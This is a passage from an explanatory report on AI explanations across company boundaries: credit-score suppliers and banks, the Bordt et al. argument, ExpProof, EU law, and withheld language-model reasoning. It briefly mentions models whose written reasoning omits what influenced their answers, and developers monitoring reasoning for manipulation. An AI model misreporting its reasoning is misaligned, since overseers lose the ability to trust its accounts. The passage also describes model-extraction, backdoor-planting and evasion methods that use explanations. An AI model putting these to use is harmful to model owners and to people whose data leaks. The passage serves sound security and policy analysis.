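Designers can avoid some of these problems by involving users before training the model. One of Hong and colleagues' interviewees, a data scientist in finance, began projects by asking business staff what they thought drove the outcome, then went through the list of available variables with them. Another, who worked in healthcare, could have ranked 200 features for doctors, but the doctors named five things they always look at. Even a list of the ten most important features helped them little unless they could act on those features. Settling what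 the screen should show took several discussions.

Users' expectations can also become part of the model itself. The head of machine learning at an internet company described using "shape constraints" to do this. Suppose that a university's staff expect that better grades will never count against an applicant. The designer can train a model *f* under the condition that

$$f(x') \geq f(x)$$

whenever applicants *x*′ and *x* are identical except that *x*′ has better grades. The staff then have a guarantee for every applicant, which they can understand without reading a chart for each one. A list of SHAP values offers no such guarantee, since it describes only one prediction.

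But users' expectations may be wrong. Another interviewee called such beliefs the client's "superstition". If the constraint makes the model much less accurate, either the users are mistaken or the data is flawed, and the designer has to find out which. The interviewee who used shape constraints said good tools for this were lacking.

The security trial offers some indirect support for joint design. The sources that Nyre-Yu and colleagues thought easier to use than the explanations included views of the data developed from analysts' feedback. The researchers had taken the format of the explanation display from mathematical work on explainable AI and assumed it would suit the analysts. This is only one comparison, and the displays also differed in content and location. Hong and colleagues report that builders value joint design, but they did not measure whether it leads to better decisions.

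### Explanations in the user's main tool

The easiest remedy may be to put the explanation next to the model's output, so that analysts don't have to change programs. Nyre-Yu and colleagues recommend thinking carefully about where to put the explanation and running a small pilot first. They did not move their own display and measure again, so nobody knows how much difference this would have made.

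Showing users the explanations probably wouldn't improve their decisions by itself. The fraud analysts in Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment were given explanations as part of their task, and they took longer to decide but lost no less money.

A security department could test this by showing the explanation on the main screen for a random half of its alerts. It could compare how long the decisions took and how often a later check proved them right. Counting how often people open the explanation would no longer make sense, because everyone would see it.

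The department would have to include ordinary alerts as well as promoted events. To have an 80% chance of detecting even a large effect, such as a rise in some outcome from 25% to 50%, it would need about 55 cases in each half. At the rate of 17 promoted events in 79 days, collecting 110 would take almost a year and a half. The same team received about 36 alerts a day, so it could collect 110 alerts in less than a week. Smaller effects would take longer to detect, and someone would have to check a sample of the dismissed alerts.

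## When designers and users belong to different organisations

When a bank builds its own credit model, a loan officer who doesn't understand a score can ask the department that trained the model. Many banks instead buy credit scores from another company. The people who could explain a score then work for a supplier that has other customers and secrets to protect, and they may have little reason to answer the loan officer's questions.

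### What a bank lacks when it buys a score

Suppose the bank sends the supplier an applicant's name, address and income, and receives a score that is too low for a loan. The supplier has combined these details with its own records, such as the applicant's past debts.

The bank would have to run the model on altered versions of the applicant's data to produce its own explanation of the score. It can change the income it sends but not the supplier's own records, and the supplier may charge for every score. The bank would want to see the training data to check an explanation from the supplier. Nadeem and colleagues traced their detector's false alarm by looking up two odd values in the training data, but the bank can't see the supplier's training data. If the bank still finds a fault, it can ignore the score, complain or change suppliers, but it can't retrain the model.

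The bank could train a small decision tree to imitate the scores it has already bought. The tree might show broad patterns, but it can't use records the bank never sees, so it may attribute the effect of missed payments to low income. The supplier might also object that the tree is a partial copy of its product.

Some suppliers have staff explain the model to clients. *Toward Best Practices for Explainable B2B Machine Learning* (Kuksenok, 2019) describes how this worked at jobpal, a Berlin company that built recruitment chatbots for other businesses. Project managers at jobpal used internal tools to find out why a chatbot made mistakes, then explained the mistakes to the client's recruiters. Unlike a chart, a project manager can answer follow-up questions and take complaints back to the engineers. But Kuksenok worked for jobpal and did not test how well clients understood the explanations.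 Clients also asked whether a chatbot was worth having, and a supplier's employee has a conflict of interest in answering that question.

*Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports on a workshop with 33 developers, designers, lawyers and policymakers. One participant said that front-line staff, such as officials who check whether farmers comply with rules, grow sceptical of a model if they can't override its predictions. Another participant's organisation had no procedure for correcting its language models when they confused Paris Hilton with Hilton hotels and the city of Paris. These are single remarks, but they suggest that an explanation is of limited use to people who can't act on it.

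### Explanations that suit the supplier

A supplier may also prefer to keep the most revealing explanation from its customers. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative from adversarial contexts in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. In a cooperative context, everyone wants to improve the system, as when a company develops a skin cancer detector with the doctors who will use it. In an adversarial context, those giving and receiving the explanation have opposing interests. For example, an applicant may want to prove that a bank's refusal was discriminatory, while the bank wants an explanation that nobody can contest.

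Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations can't resolve such a conflict. An explanation helps the applicant only if it is true, but a complicated model's output has no single true explanation, because what the model computes can be summarised in different ways. Whoever computes the explanation chooses the method, its settings and the data used for comparison, and the result depends on these choices. A company can therefore choose a convenient explanation without lying, and a critic will struggle to prove that another is more correct.

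A toy credit model shows how this works. Suppose that the score depends only on income, in thousands of euros, and on the percentage of loans in the applicant's neighbourhood that go unpaid:

$$\text{score} = 500 + 5 \times \text{income} - 10 \times \text{default rate}$$

An applicant earns €30,000 and lives where 12% of loans go unpaid. The score is 500 + 150 − 120 = 530, and the bank requires 600. In a linear model like this one, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average in a reference group. The supplier chooses the group:

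| Reference group | Average income | Average default rate | Average score | SHAP value of income | SHAP value of neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | €40,000 | 4% | 660 | −50 | −80 |
| Applicants from the same neighbourhood | €34,000 | 12% | 550 | −20 | 0 |

Both rows correctly account for the score of 530, but the neighbourhood is the main reason for the refusal in one and irrelevant in the other. A supplier that fears a discrimination claim has good reason to compare applicants with their neighbours. The supplier can also choose which counterfactuals to report. The applicant would have passed with an income of €44,000, or with their current income in an average neighbourhood, and the supplier could mention only the income.

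Real models offer many more choices. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. They also compared SHAP explanations of a breast cancer classifier that was 96% accurate with those of the same classifier trained on random labels. The explanations were hard to tell apart, so a reader could not have judged from them whether the model had learned anything.

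### The supplier, the bank and the applicant

Bordt and colleagues treat the company that develops a model and the company that uses it as a single "creator", reasoning that the developer works for the user and their interests typically align. This leaves out a conflict between the two companies. The supplier and the bank both want accurate scores, and both may want explanations that applicants can't contest. But if the model has a fault, the bank wants to know, while the supplier could lose a contract by admitting it.

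The argument therefore also applies between the two companies, though probably less strongly. Bordt and colleagues note that people have more reason to give honest explanations when they deal with each other repeatedly. A bank that buys thousands of scores can compare their explanations with one another and with later defaults, whereas the applicant usually sees only one explanation.

A contract could fix the explanation method, its settings and the reference group in advance, so that the supplier could no longer choose a convenient method for each applicant. The explanation would still depend on which of many similarly accurate models the supplier had trained. On the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a set of boosted trees also worked for a logistic regression.

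Bordt and colleagues would rather have an outside examiner test the model directly. In the toy example, the examiner could keep the applicant's income at €30,000 and change the default rate from 12% to 4%. The score would rise to 610, enough for the loan, and no choice of reference group could hide this. Explanations can still help an examiner decide which of hundreds of features to test, although Bordt and colleagues conclude that they become useless once an examiner can query the model. Nadeem and colleagues, for example, used SHAP to identify the start time as a feature worth testing. But examiners should compute their own explanations, since relying on the supplier's could lead them to miss the problem.

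### Proof that the supplier followed the method

A contract that fixes the method is worth little if the bank can't tell whether the supplier follows it. The supplier could even use one model for the scores and a more presentable one for the explanations. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, propose a cryptographic solution. Their example is a bank that explains its decisions to customers, but a supplier could use the same procedure with a bank:

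1. Before it sells any scores, the supplier publishes a *commitment* to its model. This is a string of characters that reveals nothing about the model's weights but binds the supplier to them. The supplier can also commit to the settings of the explanation method or make them public.
2. When the bank wants an explanation, it sends a random number. The supplier combines this with a secret random number to which it has also committed, and uses the result to generate the altered inputs for LIME. Neither side can pick inputs that favour it.
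3. The supplier returns the score, the LIME explanation and a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. Here, it shows that the supplier computed the explanation from the committed model in the promised way.
4. The bank's software checks the proof without seeing the weights.

With standard LIME, the supplier's computer took at most about a minute and a half to produce a proof for a neural network, and the customer's took about 0.12 seconds to check the proof, which was about 13 kilobytes. Producing a proof took almost five minutes with a version of LIME that starts from the nearest input with a different outcome. The networks had only two layers of 16 units, and LIME used 300 altered inputs. A proof for a large commercial model would take longer, because it has to cover the model's output for every altered input.

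ExpProof stops the supplier from changing the model or the method for a particular applicant, but it can't stop the supplier from choosing a convenient set-up before committing to it. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a company could train a model to make biased predictions while producing harmless-looking explanations. The proof also doesn't cover the accuracy of the applicant's data. If the supplier's records include someone else's missed payment, the explanation will be wrong about the applicant and still pass the check.

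### How much of the model an explanation gives away

People interviewed by Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues mentioned privacy and conflicts with experts as reasons to withhold explanations. A supplier also has reason to withhold them because customers or competitors could use them to copy its model. Researchers call such copying *model extraction*.

A linear model offers almost no protection. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, consider explanations that give the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature. A linear model has the form

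$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

where *x* is the list of features, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. The gradient is *w* at every input, so one explanation reveals all the weights. One prediction then reveals the constant, because *b* = *f*(*x*) − *w* · *x*. In the toy credit model, the gradient is (5, −10) and the applicant's score is 530, so *b* = 530 − (5 × 30 − 10 × 12) = 500. The bank could now calculate every future score itself and stop paying.

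If the supplier converts the result into a probability *p* with the standard logistic function, the gradient becomes *p*(1 − *p*)*w*. The bank knows *p*, so it can divide the gradient by *p*(1 − *p*) to recover the weights. It can also recover them from SHAP values by comparing two applicants. If their incomes differ by €10,000 and their SHAP values for income differ by 50, the weight on income must be 5 per €1,000, provided the supplier used the same reference group for both.

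A customer could copy a linear model even without explanations. Each exact score gives one equation, and a model with 20 features has 21 unknowns, so 21 well-chosen requests are enough. Explanations only reduce the number of requests needed.

Milli and colleagues also proved that an attacker can use gradients to reconstruct a neural network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs zero until its weighted input becomes positive. Such a network is linear as long as the same units are active. When one unit switches on or off, the gradient changes by exactly that unit's contribution. The attacker can locate these changes along a line through the input space by repeatedly halving the interval, then solve a set of equations to reconstruct the network. For *h* hidden units, this takes on the order of *h* log *h* gradient requests, regardless of the number of features. With predictions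 alone, the number of requests would also grow with the number of features. The proof requires the units' weight vectors to be linearly independent, which is impossible if there are more units than features, and it doesn't cover deeper networks.

For deeper networks, the evidence comes from experiments. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies, reports that Milli and colleagues' copy of a small image classifier reached 95% accuracy after 10 requests for gradients, compared with 1,000 requests for labels. For two larger networks, gradients reduced the number of requests about tenfold. In another study of image classifiers, a copy reached 81% accuracy with 2.5 million requests instead of 20 million, though a supplier would probably notice even 2.5 million requests from one customer. The review's 13 studies of model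 extraction use images, tables and graphs, so they don't show how much explanations would help someone copy a large language model.

Counterfactuals can be even more revealing, because each one shows where a decision changes. In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) reconstructed tree-based models, including random forests, with provably perfect fidelity. Their attack requires the nearest counterfactual within a region the attacker chooses, which few real services would offer.

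The danger from SHAP and LIME may be smaller than researchers had thought. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined an earlier attack by Oksuz and others that uses these explanations to decide which features to change in the next request. Across six datasets and five types of model, following the explanation's ranking of features was not consistently better than choosing features at random.

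LIME did help in another way. By default, it sorts numerical features into bins, and the edges of these bins were good values to try next. Using them improved the agreement between copy and original by up to 41 percentage points. But the edges are quartiles of the data that LIME uses for comparison, so an attacker with similar data can calculate them. Magara and colleagues built an attack that does this and never requests an explanation. For models with numerical features, its copies agreed with the originals 7 percentage points more often than the earlier attack's copies did.

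This attack assumes that the attacker has similar data, receives probabilities and knows the type of model. Magara and colleagues warn that their results don't show that explanations are harmless in general. Still, a bank has plenty of data about loan applicants, so a supplier that already sells it detailed scores may add little risk by including a ranked list of features. Raw gradients or unlimited counterfactuals would be riskier.

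### Why adversaries count as readers

Adversaries can use explanations for more than copying a model. Nadeem and colleagues include them as a third group of readers because they use explanations much as model users do, but with the opposite intent. An analyst reads which features made a file look malicious to investigate it, and a malware author can use the same list to find out what to change.

Their review includes several examples. Demetrio and colleagues used an explanation method to find a few bytes they could alter in a malicious program's header to evade a detector. Severi and colleagues used SHAP to choose features for a *backdoor*, a hidden pattern that an attacker plants in the training data so that the model later misclassifies any input containing it. Their attack succeeded up to three times as often as one that did not use explanations. Attackers can also alter an input to change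 the explanation without changing the prediction, which could send an analyst to the wrong part of a file.

Explanations can reveal people's private data as well as details of the model. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack in which Luo and colleagues sent their own data to commercial services to learn how inputs relate to Shapley values. Luo and colleagues could then reconstruct much of another person's private data from that person's explanation. A bank should therefore protect the explanation of a refused loan as carefully as the application.

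Other attacks try to determine whether a person's record was in the training data. On one set of home loan data, an attack based on counterfactuals identified about 5% of the training records while wrongly labelling 1% of the other records as training data. In several tests on two other datasets, it did little better than guessing.

A company that keeps explanations internal can limit who sees them, but a supplier sends them to many organisations. One of its customers may be an attacker, such as a malware author who buys an antivirus product. Removing the explanations would leave honest users with less information and would not stop every attack, because attackers can compute their own explanations from the model's predictions.

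Nadeem and colleagues found almost no research on explanations that both protect privacy and resist evasion. Researchers have since made some progress on privacy. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed, changing the explanations of image classifiers reduced the leakage of information about training records by 46.5% to 95%. By the researchers' measure, the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no defence works against every attack, so a supplier has to decide what it is protecting and from whom.

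### Who must explain a credit decision in the European Union

European law limits how far the two companies can send an applicant back and forth. Under the AI Act, the *provider* is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. In the credit example, the supplier is the provider and the bank, which uses the system, is the deployer.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limits and, where applicable, information that helps to explain its output. The provider owes this duty to the bank, as the deployer, and doesn't have to explain every score separately.

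Under Article 26, the bank must follow those instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system, inform the provider of certain risks, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them. If it refuses the loan, Article 86 entitles the applicant to an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The bank's explanation therefore depends partly on what the provider has told it.

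Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, and the National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses affected. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new date as 2 December 2027, and Data Protection Report (2026) confirms that it applies to the obligations of both providers and deployers. A lawyer might argue that the right in Article 86 already exists, because the article is in a different chapter and originally had a date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules for those systems don't apply yet.

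By October 2026, Europe's standards bodies had published only one of the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply, and it covers quality management.

Until then, applicants can rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, and it entitles those people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice has applied these rules to companies that produce scores for others.

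The *SCHUFA* case, decided in December 2023, began when a lender refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone, because the agency would not have to give one and the lender generally would not have the information.

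In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the credit agency had applied to their data. The agency could perhaps meet this requirement by explaining how far different data would have changed the result, which resembles the counterfactuals Wachter and colleagues proposed. Disclosing a complex formula would not be enough, since few people could understand it.

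The court also ruled that a country can't allow companies to refuse every request that involves a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case. This lets someone independent check an explanation without giving the model to competitors.

| Who must explain | To whom | What | When |
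|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier, as provider (AI Act, Article 13) | Bank | How to interpret and use the system's output | From 2 December 2027 |
| Bank, as deployer (AI Act, Article 26) | Applicant | That it uses a high-risk system | From 2 December 2027 |
| Bank, as deployer (AI Act, Article 86) | Applicant | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | In practice, probably from 2 December 2027 |
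| Supplier, if the bank draws strongly on its score (GDPR) | Applicant | The procedure and principles actually applied to the applicant's data | Now |

The rulings don't fully answer Bordt and colleagues' objection. A company has to describe what its model did, so it can't invent a justification. But it could still tell the applicant in the toy example that a higher income would have led to a loan, without mentioning the neighbourhood. An authority that can examine the model is much better placed to notice what the company left out.

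If a bank uses a score as one consideration among several and doesn't draw strongly on it, the *SCHUFA* ruling may not oblige the supplier to explain the score. The AI Act would eventually require the bank to explain it, so banks have a reason to negotiate for explanations and testing rights before they sign a contract.

### Summaries of a language model's reasoning

Businesses that reach a language model over the internet have a similar problem. They send text to the developer's servers and receive an answer, but they usually can't inspect the model or its training data. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but three leading developers, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have given customers summaries of this text instead of the full version.

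OpenAI withheld the full reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model, from customers when it released the model in September 2024. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), it gave user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring as its reasons. It wanted to read the model's unaltered reasoning for signs of manipulation, so it did not want to train the model to make that text presentable. It also did not want to show customers text that might break its rules. Google replaced the full reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro with summaries in May 2025. Anthropic, which had shown the full reasoning of an earlier model, introduced summaries with Claude 4 the same month. Its documentation mentioned preventing misuse, and it invited customers who needed the full text to ask for access.

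Developers who withhold a model's full reasoning have much the same competitive reason as a credit agency. A competitor could train a cheaper model on the full reasoning, which shows how the original works through a problem as well as what it answers. Customers who want the full reasoning can run a model with published weights, such as DeepSeek-R1, on their own computers.

Some business customers objected strongly when Google replaced Gemini's full reasoning with a summary. VentureBeat (2025), in *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers 'debugging blind'*, reported complaints from developers who had used the full reasoning to find the step where Gemini went wrong and now had to guess. OpenAI and Anthropic have also charged customers for the full reasoning, even though customers can't read it.

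Companies that build products on another company's model are both users and designers. For example, a company that builds a support chatbot on Gemini uses Google's model but designs the chatbot, and its customers will blame it when the chatbot fails. It needs an explanation suited to designers, but receives one written for users. Even the full text of a model's reasoning isn't always faithful, because it can omit things that influenced the answer.

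A business can learn about known weaknesses from a system card, but not why its chatbot gave a customer the wrong refund. Fewer than a third of the end users in Smith and colleagues' survey knew of system cards.

### Evaluators with insider-like access

Outside evaluators can examine some of what customers can't see. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

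OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

These agreements could reduce the conflict between secrecy and explanation by letting outside evaluators check a developer's claims without publishing the model. The Court of Justice did something similar when it allowed an authority to examine a trade secret. But unlike bank examiners, who get their powers from the law, these evaluators depend on agreements with the companies they examine, and they can't make a developer correct the faults they report. A business customer may learn from their reports whether a model tends to mislead people, but will still have to ask the developer why the model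 gave a particular answer.
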